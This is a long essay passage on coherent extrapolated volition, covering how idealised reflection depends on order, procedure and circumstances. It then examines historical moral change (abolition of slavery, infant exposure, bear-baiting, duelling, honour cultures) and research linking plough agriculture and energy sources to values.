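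An average difference between groups can also make people look less stable than they are. Suppose 70% of people accept a principle after seeing the cases in one order, and 50% accept it after seeing them in the other. This could happen if only a fifth of people would change their answer with the order. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), Joanna Demaree-Cotton reanalysed experiments of this kind and concluded that moral intuitions are much more reliable than critics had suggested.

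These experiments are only indirect evidence about idealised people. The participants spent minutes on the questions, not years. Each saw the cases in only one order and could not compare their answers with those they would have given in the other. Some of the effect may also come from wanting to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man may feel obliged to condemn the diversion too. Wanting to be consistent is sensible, but here it means that which judgement changes depends on which case came first.

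An idealised person could look at both orders, notice that their answers differ, and think about why. The experiments don't show whether that person would find a reason to trust one answer more or would feel torn. But they show that training, a short pause and familiarity with the problem are not enough to remove the order effect, so a designer can't assume it will vanish once the idealised person is clever and well read.

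Two LessWrong members argued about whether such mistakes tell us anything about morality itself. One said that careful enough reasoning must at least not depend on order or mood, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about morality that carefully. The other compared today's moralists to the Pythagoreans, the ancient Greek school that treated numbers with religious awe. The Pythagoreans probably gave different answers to the same problem depending on how it was worded, but this didn't stop later mathematicians from reasoning carefully about numbers.

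The comparison is encouraging, but mathematicians had an easier task because they could agree on a few simple rules for numbers and then check each other's proofs. As the Pythagoreans' defender admitted, human preferences are far more complicated than the number line, and people have much stronger feelings about them.

### Who chooses the procedure?

A designer has to choose the conditions of reflection as well as its order. The idealised person might reflect alone or in a group, calmly or with strong feelings, for a year or for a million years. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that there are many such procedures and that nothing makes any one of them the right one.

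He criticises the view that something is valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value it. On this view, there are no true answers about what is valuable for you until we have chosen a procedure for idealising you, so we can't choose the procedure by checking which one gives true answers. The problem is easier in principle for a moral realist, because for her the best procedure is the one that most reliably finds the moral truth, even if she can't tell which one that is.

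Carlsmith considers three ways to justify a choice of procedure. One is to rely on facts about the world. More knowledge helps people avoid mistakes about how to get what they want, but it doesn't show them how to settle conflicts between the things they want. For example, it doesn't show them how much simplicity should count when a simple moral principle conflicts with a strong intuition about a particular case. Simple theories have done well in physics, but that may be because nature is simple, and we can't assume the same about what we should value.

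Another option is to use the reflection procedure the person already favours. But people can be undecided about procedures too. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob, who would set up one kind of inner parliament to settle his values on a rainy day and a different kind after a better breakfast. Asking Bob which he prefers on reflection may just produce another answer that depends on his circumstances at the time. Some people would also choose badly. A man might want to settle his beliefs early and never hear another argument, and most of us would say he wouldn't want this if he understood more.

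This suggests using the procedure the person would favour if idealised, but we would first have to choose a procedure to idealise them. Carlsmith compares this to voting on the best voting system and insisting on counting the votes with the best system.

Asking whether people are glad they went through a procedure is too easy a test, because almost any procedure that changes what people care about could pass it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no lies or errors of logic but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist thinks of it as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she thinks it opened her eyes.

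A commenter under *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gave a gentler example. Humans could design a paradise for dogs, removing their wish to dominate one another and teaching them to enjoy more complex pleasures, and perhaps even to make art. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. But someone replied that not complaining about a change afterwards is different from willingly choosing it.

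We could check each step of someone's reflection by having many copies of them think about it. Carlsmith imagined ten copies who spend a thousand years on every step, then wondered why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. If the procedure's output is supposed to define what is valuable, any stopping point looks arbitrary, because a longer check might have found a mistake.

He also describes two replies to his argument. One is that all the reasonable procedures may lead to roughly the same values, so it wouldn't matter which we chose. The other is that we can tolerate some disagreement between them. Your plausible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but probably none of them would want you to spend your life eating bricks or torturing cats, so these would be real mistakes.

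Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to create their values by choosing. He thinks of the idealised versions of himself as advisers, and it is up to him which to trust. This works better for one person than for a scheme like CEV, because Carlsmith is deciding about his own life if he ignores an adviser who has become strange and cold, while the designers of a scheme for everyone would be choosing advisers for billions of other people.

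### Growing up together

Because CEV extrapolates what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", one person's early change of mind can influence everyone else's.

Michael Macy and his colleagues studied this kind of influence in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019). They divided more than 4,000 Americans into separate groups, or "worlds", and asked for their opinions on issues that had no established link to either party. In some worlds, people answered independently. In others, they could see whether Democrats or Republicans had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. The parties divided much more sharply in the worlds with social influence, but which party took which side varied from world to world and could depend on a few early answers.

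The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar issues, so most people probably had no firm opinion to begin with. We shouldn't expect a handful of early answers to decide whether a society approves of murder. But an idealised humanity will face many new questions, such as how much the interests of artificial minds should count. If its members can see what others in their group think, the result may depend on who spoke first. Extrapolating each person's values separately would avoid this, but people would then lose the chance to correct one another.

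A person's wider circumstances may matter even more than the opinions of others. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, XiXiDu argued that a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of game could, in different circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician who cares only about understanding reality, but that it would be silly to say the hunter secretly wants to solve mathematical problems. XiXiDu concluded that people have no values that they "really" want, because a dramatic change in someone's circumstances also changes their values.

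XiXiDu thought that education is one of the circumstances that change what people want, even when they study only to get what they already want. A hunter who studies ethics to help his tribe may end up wanting to end poverty in a country he had never heard of. Someone who used to cooperate with others may read some game theory and start to cheat them.

Some commenters disagreed. One thought the cooperative person had just misunderstood game theory, which doesn't stop you from caring about the other player. Another argued that even if what someone should want depends on many circumstances, there can still be a fact about what they should want in each.

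This would suit someone who is deciding what to do in circumstances they already have. A vegetarian mathematician and a hunter can each do what suits their own life. But the scheme has to specify the circumstances in which the idealised hunter reflects. If he goes to university, he may become a mathematician, and if he stays in the forest with wiser companions, he may become a better chief. Like Railton's adviser, neither has to want for the actual hunter what he wants for himself, but the two might still give different advice.

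Wei Dai made a similar point about a proposal to learn people's values by placing them in virtual environments with false memories and observing what they do. He argued that someone with different life experiences will become a different person with different values. The experiment would then reveal what these new people want, and the designers would have to decide which of them represents the original person.

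Alex Flint, who has written about several gaps in CEV, asked what kind of environment allows wisdom to grow. He imagined a world where AI researchers believe in astrology. To extrapolate someone, they build a simulated world for that person to live in for a very long time. They adjust the simulation whenever it fails to match their beliefs about the planets. The person then concludes from careful observation that the planets control people's lives. However well this person reasons, all the evidence they can find supports the researchers' mistake.

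Astrology is a factual error, so the researchers could in principle avoid it by giving the person real astronomical records. It's harder to see how to correct the simulation when the assumption concerns people. Designers in 1800 who were convinced that freed slaves could not support themselves could build a simulated economy in which freed slaves always starved. A kind and intelligent person inside it could then conclude that slavery was a mercy. Even if the person's fundamental value was compassion throughout, the AI would act on that conclusion, and the designers would take it as confirmation of what they already believed.

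Flint argues that asking an AI to work out what its designers meant by "wiser" and to build suitable surroundings works only if the designers had something definite in mind. If they have no clear idea of what makes people wise, the AI won't find one by examining their thoughts.

A powerful AI would also be part of people's surroundings. A commenter under *Topics to discuss CEV* pointed out that his future desires would depend on his experiences, which would depend on the AI's actions, which would depend on its estimate of his future desires. He saw no reason why this circle should settle on one answer. The designers could break the circle by placing the idealised person in an imaginary world without the AI, but they would have to decide what that world was like.

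### Reflecting for a year instead of a million years

A commenter in the LessWrong thread with the bank-account joke suggested that a moderate amount of idealisation may be fairly stable. If you became twice as intelligent, with ten times as much information and ten times as long to think, different routes might change your values in much the same direction, even if they would lead to different places in the limit. He compared this to rolling into a valley whose floor is full of small hollows, where every path leads down into the valley but different paths end in different hollows. He therefore proposed stopping the extrapolation at a moderately superhuman level, while it still gives a sensible result.

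The astrologers show that even moderate idealisation can go wrong if the surroundings are badly designed. But this proposal answers several other worries. It avoids Carlsmith's endless checking, because the scheme is no longer meant to find a perfect result. It also reduces the risk that the idealised person goes mad or becomes someone we can't understand. A commenter under *Topics to discuss CEV* observed that nobody has ever lived for a thousand years. The desires of a person who had might come from faults that appear only when a human brain runs for longer than it evolved to, and an AI could not tell these faults from wisdom.

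Designers could test for stability by extrapolating someone along several routes of reflection for one simulated year, then two, then four, and stopping when the results began to diverge. They would still have to decide how much disagreement to allow, but that is a more modest choice than picking one procedure for ever.

Nobody has tried moderate idealisation, so there is no direct evidence that it is stable. The order experiments are mildly discouraging, because a little reflection didn't reduce the order effects. Everyday life is more encouraging, because people who sleep on a decision or talk it over with a sensible friend often notice the same obvious mistakes, whatever order they think about things in.

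Agreement at a moderate level may also be less useful than it sounds if a very powerful AI acts on the result. Scott Alexander, in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018), pointed out that different ideas of what is good tend to agree about ordinary cases and disagree about extreme ones. Two versions of you might agree that pleasure and achievement both matter but differ slightly over how much. They would give the same advice about curing malaria, but they might want completely different things done with a distant galaxy.

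The other drawback is that a person who changes less keeps more of their starting views. A slave-owning planter in 1800, given accurate facts, a calm mind and ten more years to think, might reach the same conclusions by every route and still believe he was entitled to own people. In the two-argument model, someone who starts at 0.4 ends at 0.2 and someone who starts at 0.7 ends at 0.85, whichever argument comes first. The two people end further apart than they began.

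## Have fundamental moral values changed in history?

The planter who reflects for ten years and still thinks he may own people is imaginary, but real slave-owners defended themselves in speeches, sermons and pamphlets, so we can check which of their defences rested on false beliefs. Historians have similar evidence about Greeks and Romans who left newborn babies outdoors, Londoners who paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear, and gentlemen who shot at each other over insults. We can apply the facts test to each practice by asking what its supporters and critics would still disagree about if they agreed on the facts.

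### What defenders of slavery believed

Albersmeier (2022) observes in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that philosophers cite the abolition of slavery in Britain and the United States more often than any other example of moral progress. For most of the eighteenth century, British merchants bought people in West Africa and sold them to planters across the Atlantic. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most Britons who thought about the trade at all believed it could not be changed.

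Defenders of slavery made many factual claims. They said that African armies had captured the slaves in just wars and would otherwise have killed them, so slavery had saved their lives. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history of the British abolitionist movement, says that people came to regard this argument as a convenient fiction in the second half of the eighteenth century. Defenders also claimed that the slave trade trained sailors for the navy. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson went through ships' crew lists and found that the trade was killing sailors in large numbers. Planters also claimed that Africans were unfit for freedom, that slaves lived better than the English poor, and that the Bible permitted slavery.

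The critics answered these claims and also tried to make people confront what they already knew. They distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Josiah Wedgwood's factory made medallions of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Some critics also predicted that free workers would produce more than slaves did.

In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Brown says that the planters disputed this prediction and turned out to be largely right. Jamaica's sugar production fell sharply after emancipation. If the British had opposed slavery because they thought free labour was more profitable, we would expect many to have changed their minds. Few did, so their opposition probably didn't depend on that belief.

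Correcting the planters' errors would have removed many of their arguments for slavery, but they would still have profited from it. Thomas Jefferson owned about 600 people in his lifetime, yet wrote that he trembled for his country when he remembered that God was just. Someone who thinks a practice is wrong but continues it for profit shares the critics' moral view without acting on it.

Other defenders did seem to believe what they said. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian writing in the 1850s, argued that slavery was the best condition for workers of any race, because masters looked after them in sickness and old age while factory owners didn't. His argument depends on a favourable view of how masters behaved, not on a belief in racial inferiority. The facts test has less effect on someone who knows how much slaves suffer but thinks that the suffering of Africans matters less, because he could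 learn everything about the *Brookes* without changing his mind.

Brown doubts that many people needed new moral insight to see that slavery was wrong. Roman lawyers described it as contrary to nature, and similar statements appear in nearly every religious and ethical tradition. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks most of us know is cruel but do anyway. On this view, abolition was mainly a change in what people were willing to do about a value they already held.

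Brown also treats the many defences of slavery as a sign of uneasy consciences. This seems right for the 1770s, when American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. Such defences are weaker evidence of unease in ancient Rome, because a writer with no doubts may still answer a critic.

One commenter on *Value evolution*, a LessWrong post, thought that a Roman brought to the present wouldn't be horrified to find no slaves, only surprised that we could feed people without them. The Roman's support for slavery would then be a derivative value. Another commenter pointed out that many people today think criminals deserve punishment for its own sake, and would oppose gentler prisons even if these reduced crime. Romans might have felt the same way about slaves.

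All this concerns free people. Enslaved people resisted slavery wherever they could, by running away, rebelling and forming their own communities. A value-extrapolation scheme that consulted everyone alive in 1750 would have included them, and they already knew, without a movement in London, that their own enslavement was bad. But people can want freedom for themselves without opposing slavery in general. In 1739 the Maroons of Jamaica, many of whom had escaped from slavery or were descended from people who had, signed a treaty that recognised their freedom and obliged them to return other runaways.

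The white abolitionists' values also differed from ours. Brown says that almost none of them asked enslaved people what they wanted, that nearly all expected freed slaves to keep working, and that almost every European of the time believed in racial inferiority in some form. Supporting abolition therefore required a much smaller change in values than supporting racial equality would have.

### Was abolition a lucky accident?

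In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill used Brown's history to argue that slavery could still be legal and widespread today if events had gone differently. Many readers found this hard to believe.

Before the 1780s, Brown says, people challenged particular kinds of slavery but didn't organise to end slavery itself. In the sixteenth century, for example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the Native Americans it had conquered. Brown thinks the American Revolution created the conditions for an organised movement. It divided the political elite that had kept quiet about slavery, and after the war the British began to see opposition to the slave trade as a sign of personal and national virtue. Without the war, the empire's planter lobby would have been bigger, and London would have been afraid to provoke the American colonies.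 Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses how unusual this moment was, while MacAskill puts more emphasis on the choices activists made.

The best-known rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy says research in the 1970s disproved the claim about falling profits, but the claim about free-market ideas lasted longer.

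The costs of abolition are hard to reconcile with the theory that slavery ended because its profits were declining. MacAskill reports that the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half when slavery ended, and that Parliament paid slave-owners £20 million, or 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it almost 2% of national income a year for sixty years. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

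*Value evolution* offers a cruder economic theory, that people adopt a moral reform only when it benefits those in power. It suggests that the northern United States opposed slavery because northern farms had short growing seasons and didn't need workers all year. Commenters replied that factories can use workers all year, that most of the tropical colonies abolished slavery before the United States did, and that machines didn't pick most American cotton until the mid-twentieth century.

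Economic change could still have contributed to abolition indirectly. Brown thinks the most promising version of this argument concerns people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented slave owners. He accepts that historians haven't settled how the Industrial Revolution and abolition were connected.

Another view is that reasoning made abolition likely. The historian David Eltis has argued that once north-western Europeans believed in equal rights and freedom from coercion, consistency pushed them towards opposing slavery. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, argues more broadly that social movements, scientific discoveries and experiments in living tend to push societies towards moral improvement, but don't guarantee it.

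MacAskill replies that people can live with an inconsistency for a very long time. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, and Mississippi ran a prison farm much like a plantation well into the twentieth century. But if people resolve inconsistencies slowly, this shows only that abolition could have come much later, not that it would never have come.

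The best evidence that reason leads people to reject slavery would be several abolition movements that began independently, but there is little such evidence. French thinkers such as Montesquieu and Condorcet condemned slavery, but Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson. France abolished slavery in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. Brown says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. This seems too strong, since enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolution, and Vermont and Pennsylvania passed laws against slavery before the British movement began. The Crooked Timber post *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill's book for crediting moral change with results that owed a great deal to revolts, war and payments to slave-owners.

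Brown has given two different estimates. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in the other interview he said only that they weren't inevitable and that he wasn't calling them unlikely. The estimates differ partly because he considers the start of a movement the improbable step. He thinks some law against slavery became far more likely once a movement existed and every generation argued about the issue.

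The length of time also matters. If a strong movement had a 5% chance of beginning in each decade after 1780, the chance of at least one beginning in the 24 decades up to 2020 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If the chance per decade were 0.5%, the total would be only about 11%. Both rates are consistent with a movement having begun in the 1780s. Since abolition spread round the world in a single wave, we have only one case and can't tell which rate is closer.

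Even if abolition was a lucky accident, that wouldn't make opposition to slavery arbitrary. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until other botanists reached similar results in 1900. Scientists could easily have noticed sooner or later, but the laws would have been the same. People can also overlook a good moral argument for a long time.

Moral realists can accept this comparison. But anyone who thinks moral claims are true because idealised people would endorse them has to ask what people in 1750 would have concluded if they had known more and reflected longer. Brown's evidence is encouraging for this view. If most Britons already felt that slavery was wrong when they were forced to look at it, their idealised selves would probably have condemned it, whether or not later generations abolished it. And if factories had made abolition inevitable by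 making slavery unprofitable, that wouldn't have shown that slavery was wrong.

Historical accidents matter more if living with a practice changes what people would think of it on reflection. Early American slave-owners often called slavery a necessary evil. By 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina was calling it "a positive good". If slavery had survived into the present, designers who extrapolated today's values might be starting from people with fewer doubts about slavery than Thomas Jefferson had.

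### Babies on the rubbish heap

In a letter from 1 BC, Hilarion, a worker in Egypt, asks his pregnant wife not to worry and promises to send her money. He also tells her to keep the baby if it is a boy and to expose it if it is a girl. Greek and Roman families commonly exposed babies by leaving them at a rubbish heap or another public place. The baby died unless a stranger took it in, often to raise as a slave.

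Many parents were poor and had no reliable contraception. Others didn't want to pay a dowry or divide an inheritance. Some presumably told themselves that somebody would rescue the child. The historian John Boswell argued in *The Kindness of Strangers* (1988) that most abandoned children were rescued, though other historians think a great many died. Philosophers approved of exposure in some cases, and Aristotle wanted a law against raising deformed children.

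The practice of exposing infants had critics at the time. Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher, called it murder and wrote that wild animals usually reached the babies before any rescuer did. The Stoic Musonius Rufus was especially shocked by rich parents who exposed younger children so that the older ones would inherit more. He thought brothers were worth more than money. Christians condemned the practice too, and in 374 a Christian emperor made killing an infant a capital crime.

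Better knowledge and better circumstances would have prevented many of these deaths. Christian Europe disapproved of exposure for centuries, but desperate parents kept abandoning babies. In 1756, London's Foundling Hospital agreed to accept every child brought to it. It received nearly 15,000 in under four years, and about two-thirds of them died. So we can't infer that parents had different values from ours just because they abandoned a baby.

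Poverty doesn't explain Musonius's rich parents or Aristotle's law, though. Greek families generally didn't accept a newborn as a member of the household until a ceremony several days after the birth, so some may have thought that a baby didn't yet fully count. Knowing more biology wouldn't necessarily change this view. In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), the American philosopher Michael Tooley argued that newborns have no right to life because they have no idea of themselves as beings that continue through time. Few people agree with him, but he wasn't ignorant of the facts.

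### Bears in London and birds in Arizona

Elizabethan Londoners of every class, including the queen, enjoyed watching mastiffs attack a bear chained to a stake. Elsewhere in England people baited bulls, and some towns required butchers to bait them before slaughter because this was supposed to make the meat tender. Defenders also said baiting kept Englishmen brave. When Parliament considered a ban on bull-baiting in 1800, the politician William Windham objected that it would take away an amusement of the poor while still allowing the rich to hunt. The bill failed by two votes, and Parliament didn't ban baiting until 1835.

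The critics made several arguments against cruelty to animals. The Puritan Philip Stubbes asked in 1583 how a Christian could enjoy watching one animal tear another apart. William Hogarth's engravings of 1751 show a boy who tortures a dog and grows up to be a murderer. The clergyman Humphry Primatt argued in 1776 that pain is an evil whether a human or an animal feels it.

Of the four historical changes, this is the one least explained by a difference in factual beliefs. People did not bait bears to make the meat tender. A few philosophers thought animals were machines without feelings, but the spectators came to see a furious bear and could hear it roar. In both Brandt's and David Lewis's theories, vividly imagining something can change what we want, yet these spectators watched the bear suffer from a few yards away and came back the following week.

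They may still have thought the bear's pain regrettable but less important than their entertainment, just as many people today regret the suffering of chickens but care more about cheap meat. Windham's complaint was also partly fair, because hunting foxes with dogs remained legal in England until 2005. Some of the reformers may have objected more to rowdy crowds than to the animals' suffering.

We can't interview Elizabethans, but Richard Brandt interviewed living people whose attitude to animals seemed different from his own society's. In the 1940s he stayed among the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, and questioned them about right and wrong. He reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One man told him that nobody objected to this.

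Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi and white Americans had different attitudes to the treatment of animals, such as a Hopi belief that birds felt no pain or that animals who suffered would be rewarded after death. He found none. If anything, the Hopi seemed to consider animals closer to humans than white Americans did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he concluded that the two groups differed in basic moral attitudes and not just in their other beliefs.

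Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She argued that two groups are disagreeing about the same thing only if they understand the action in the same way, which is very hard for an outsider to establish. She also warned against treating a few informants as the voice of a culture, since people within any culture disagree.

Both points apply to the man who said that nobody objected. He could have meant that the Hopi thought the game was fine, or that they thought it was a pity but not worth scolding a child for. White Americans of the 1940s also went to rodeos and boiled lobsters alive, so a visiting Hopi philosopher might have reported something similar about them. Still, if Moody-Adams's standard is too strict, nobody could ever show that two cultures disagree about a fundamental value, or that they agree. Brandt did more than most philosophers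 to rule out differences in belief. His study is reasonable evidence that animal suffering mattered more to one group than to the other, but it was a single piece of fieldwork, and nobody can now repeat it under the same conditions.

The encyclopedia also mentions a more systematic study by Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016). They told people in ten societies short stories about someone who did harm either on purpose or by accident. Intentions affected moral judgements much more in Los Angeles than in some of the small-scale societies, such as the Yasawa Islands in Fiji. One reason may be that people in parts of the Pacific consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking. If so, the difference is partly in beliefs about other minds.

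### Duels and insults

In 1804, the night before Aaron Burr shot him in a duel, the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote down his reasons for not wanting to fight. He had religious and moral objections to duelling, a family who needed him, and debts. But he thought that if he refused, he would lose the respect he needed to be useful in public life.

Hamilton already agreed with the critics of duelling and knew the facts, but he fought because other gentlemen would despise a man who refused a challenge. If they had all stopped caring at once, he could have declined without changing any fundamental value. Army officers were under similar pressure, as their colleagues could force out an officer who ignored an insult.

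In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that educated people in Britain knew and mostly accepted the arguments against duelling long before it died out there in the mid-nineteenth century. Francis Bacon had attacked the practice as a prosecutor in 1614, and the churches had condemned it long before that. Appiah thinks duelling ended because it became ridiculous, partly because shopkeepers had started duelling too. French and German gentlemen had access to the same arguments but went on duelling until the First World War.

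If Appiah is right, neither new facts nor new arguments ended the duel. But this isn't clearly moral drift, because British gentlemen still cared about honour. They had changed their minds about which actions were honourable, and that depends on what other people admire. The facts test leaves the narrower question of whether an insult could justify violence even if nobody would think less of you for ignoring it.

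The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied a modern form of this disagreement in *Culture of Honor* (1996). White men in the American South commit more homicides than those in the North, and the difference comes mainly from killings that start with an argument. In surveys, white southerners approved more than northerners did of violence in response to an insult or to protect home and family, but not of violence in general.

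In the best-known experiments, white male students at the University of Michigan had to walk down a corridor to hand in a questionnaire. The researchers' assistant bumped into some of them and called them an obscene name. The researchers measured the students' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, before and after. Among southerners, cortisol rose by 79% in those who were insulted and 42% in those who weren't. Among northerners, it rose by 33% in those who were insulted and 39% in those who weren't.

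In another version, a very large man then walked towards the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners who hadn't been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside.

Nisbett and Cohen also wrote to employers across the country in the name of a job applicant with a criminal conviction. In some letters he had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In others he had stolen cars because his family needed money. In the 112 replies they analysed, southern employers were friendlier than northern ones to the applicant who had killed, but not to the thief.

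Nisbett and Cohen's explanation was that many settlers in the South came from herding regions such as parts of Scotland. A herd is easy to steal, so where the law was weak, a reputation for violent revenge helped protect it. The attitude lasted after most of the herds had gone.

Later research has tested parts of this account, with mixed results. Hans IJzerman and colleagues (2007) bumped into and insulted men travelling on Dutch trains, and found that those who cared more about honour became angrier. The study had only 42 participants. Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin (2000) reanalysed southern homicide rates and found no good evidence that herding explained them. Pauline Grosjean (2014) found more homicide today in southern counties where more Scottish and Scots-Irish people had settled by 1790, but no such pattern in the North. She thought the tradition had survived where legal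 institutions were weak.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) used Nisbett and Cohen's work to argue that some moral disagreements would persist under ideal conditions. They found it implausible that either southerners or northerners were ignorant of some relevant fact or were being irrational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the important reply that failing to reflect on your moral beliefs and make them coherent is itself a shortcoming. The experiments don't show that the difference would survive such reflection. A southerner who learned that his anger came from the needs of long-dead shepherds might decide to ignore it, or might still decide that a man should stand up for himself.

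The experiments also measure different things. Cortisol is evidence of stress, not of a moral judgement, and a man can be furious about an insult and still think that hitting people is wrong. The letters are better evidence of moral judgement, but an employer who sympathises with a killer may think the killer had a good excuse without thinking he did the right thing.

*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) rejects the herding explanation and proposes that honour is a system of rules for competing over prestige. On this account, honour differs from liberal morality more deeply than Doris and Plakias assumed, which would help their argument. But the paper concludes that there may be several genuine sets of values rather than no moral truth, because honour continues to attract people and seems morally plausible in some situations. An idealised person might then recognise both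 honour and gentleness as good, and still have to decide which matters more when someone insults him.

### New values or new weights?

None of these changes required a value that nobody had held before. The critics appealed to mercy, brotherhood, family affection and the will of God, which their opponents also cared about. Sauer argues that strong evidence points to moral agreement across cultures and periods, so societies had no great initial disagreement to overcome. That may be true of which values people hold. The disagreements that remain after the facts test are mostly about how much one value matters compared with another and whose interests count.

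Suppose, for example, that baiting a bear causes it 40 units of suffering and gives the crowd 10 units of enjoyment, and that a person gives the bear's suffering a weight of *w* relative to human enjoyment. That person will oppose baiting if 40*w* is greater than 10, or *w* is greater than 0.25. An Elizabethan with a weight of 0.2 therefore supports baiting and a Victorian with a weight of 0.3 wants it banned, even though their values are quite similar.

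The Elizabethan could also come to support a ban without any change in values. If theatres and football offered nearly as much fun, a ban might reduce the crowd's enjoyment by only 6 units. The threshold would then fall to 0.15, and someone with a weight of 0.2 would support a ban. Likewise, supporting the abolition of slavery may have required less moral change from a Nottingham shopkeeper, who could sign a petition and lose almost nothing, than from a Jamaican planter.

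If people give an individual's suffering no weight, making a practice less useful won't give them a moral reason to stop it. Some defenders of slavery may have seen the suffering of Africans this way, and some Greek parents the suffering of newborns. These are the best historical candidates for a fundamental change in who counts, though hypocrisy and self-interest make it hard to say how many people really held such views. Baiting and honour violence fit better with a change in how much weight people give different moral considerations.

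The date of a ban shows only when enough powerful people came to support it. To find out whether people had changed how much weight they gave to different values, and why, we would need to ask large numbers of them the same questions over many years.

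## What do measurements show about the causes and direction of moral change?

Since 1972 the General Social Survey has asked Americans about moral questions such as abortion, capital punishment and sex before marriage, often repeating the same wording. No surveys like this exist from when people took up farming, so to find out whether people's surroundings shaped their values in the distant past, researchers have to compare people alive today whose ancestors lived in different ways.

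### Ploughs and women's work

In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had made societies less equal. Men and women can share the work fairly easily if they farm with hoes or digging sticks. A plough takes a lot of upper-body strength to control and is hard to use while minding a small child. So where farmers used ploughs, men did most of the field work and women worked in or near the home. Boserup thought people came to see this arrangement as natural.

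Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested her idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They used anthropologists' records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed to estimate how much of each present-day population descends from groups that used the plough. People with plough-using ancestors had less equal attitudes on survey questions such as whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Fewer of their women worked for pay, ran businesses or took part in politics. The same pattern appeared between countries, between districts of the same country and between ethnic groups in the same district.

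Societies that already wanted women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough, in which case the causation would run the other way. To check, Alesina and colleagues used differences in soil and climate. Ploughing helps much more with some crops, such as wheat and barley, than with others, such as sorghum and millet, so farmers on land that suits wheat have more reason to use the plough, whatever they think about women. Comparing places by their land supported the original finding. This method assumes that the land didn't affect gender roles in some other way, for instance by making wheat-growing regions richer, and it's hard to be completely sure of that.

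The study's most telling evidence comes from the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among those who grew up in the same country, under the same laws, people whose ancestors had used ploughs were less supportive of gender equality, although few of them had probably ever used a plough themselves. Alesina and colleagues also found that fewer women from these backgrounds had paid work. Attitudes that once went with a way of farming can therefore outlast it by generations, probably because parents pass them on.

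It is less clear that these attitudes are fundamental values. Someone who thinks women make worse politicians holds a belief that evidence could correct. Someone who would give a scarce job to a man may assume that he has a family to feed and that a woman doesn't. The surveys don't distinguish such factual beliefs from a conviction that women's interests matter less, and idealisation should remove the beliefs if they are false.

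Attitudes can still change in societies with a heritage of ploughing. Swedes descend from people who ploughed for thousands of years, and Sweden now has some of the most equal attitudes to gender in the world. Alesina and colleagues warn against concluding that only history matters.

### Does each age get the values it needs?

In 1982 the British archaeologist Ian Morris was working on an excavation in a Greek village when an old farmer rode past on a donkey. The farmer's wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. Someone asked why she wasn't riding, and the farmer said that she didn't have a donkey. More than thirty years later, Morris wrote *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* to explain why his values differed so much from the farmer's, according to Kasabov's review of the same title.

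In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris argues that long-term changes in values depend on how societies get their energy. Foragers hunt and gather, farmers use domesticated plants and animals, and modern societies burn coal, oil and gas. Writing for IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, the philosopher John Danaher summarises the typical values that Morris finds in each type of society.

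| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | about 5,000 kcal | up to 30,000 kcal | over 230,000 kcal in the West by the 1970s |
| Violence | sometimes acceptable | mainly for rulers to use | rarely acceptable |
| Political inequality | unacceptable | natural | unacceptable in theory |
| Wealth inequality | unacceptable | natural | acceptable within limits |
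| Gender inequality | acceptable, fairly mild | acceptable, severe | increasingly unacceptable |

Morris argues that "each age gets the thought it needs", and he explains this by competition between societies. Large farming societies had to organize a great deal of labour, and he thinks those whose members respected rank grew bigger and better organized than their rivals. Other societies copied them or lost to them. He doesn't claim that farmers worked out that having kings would improve the harvest.

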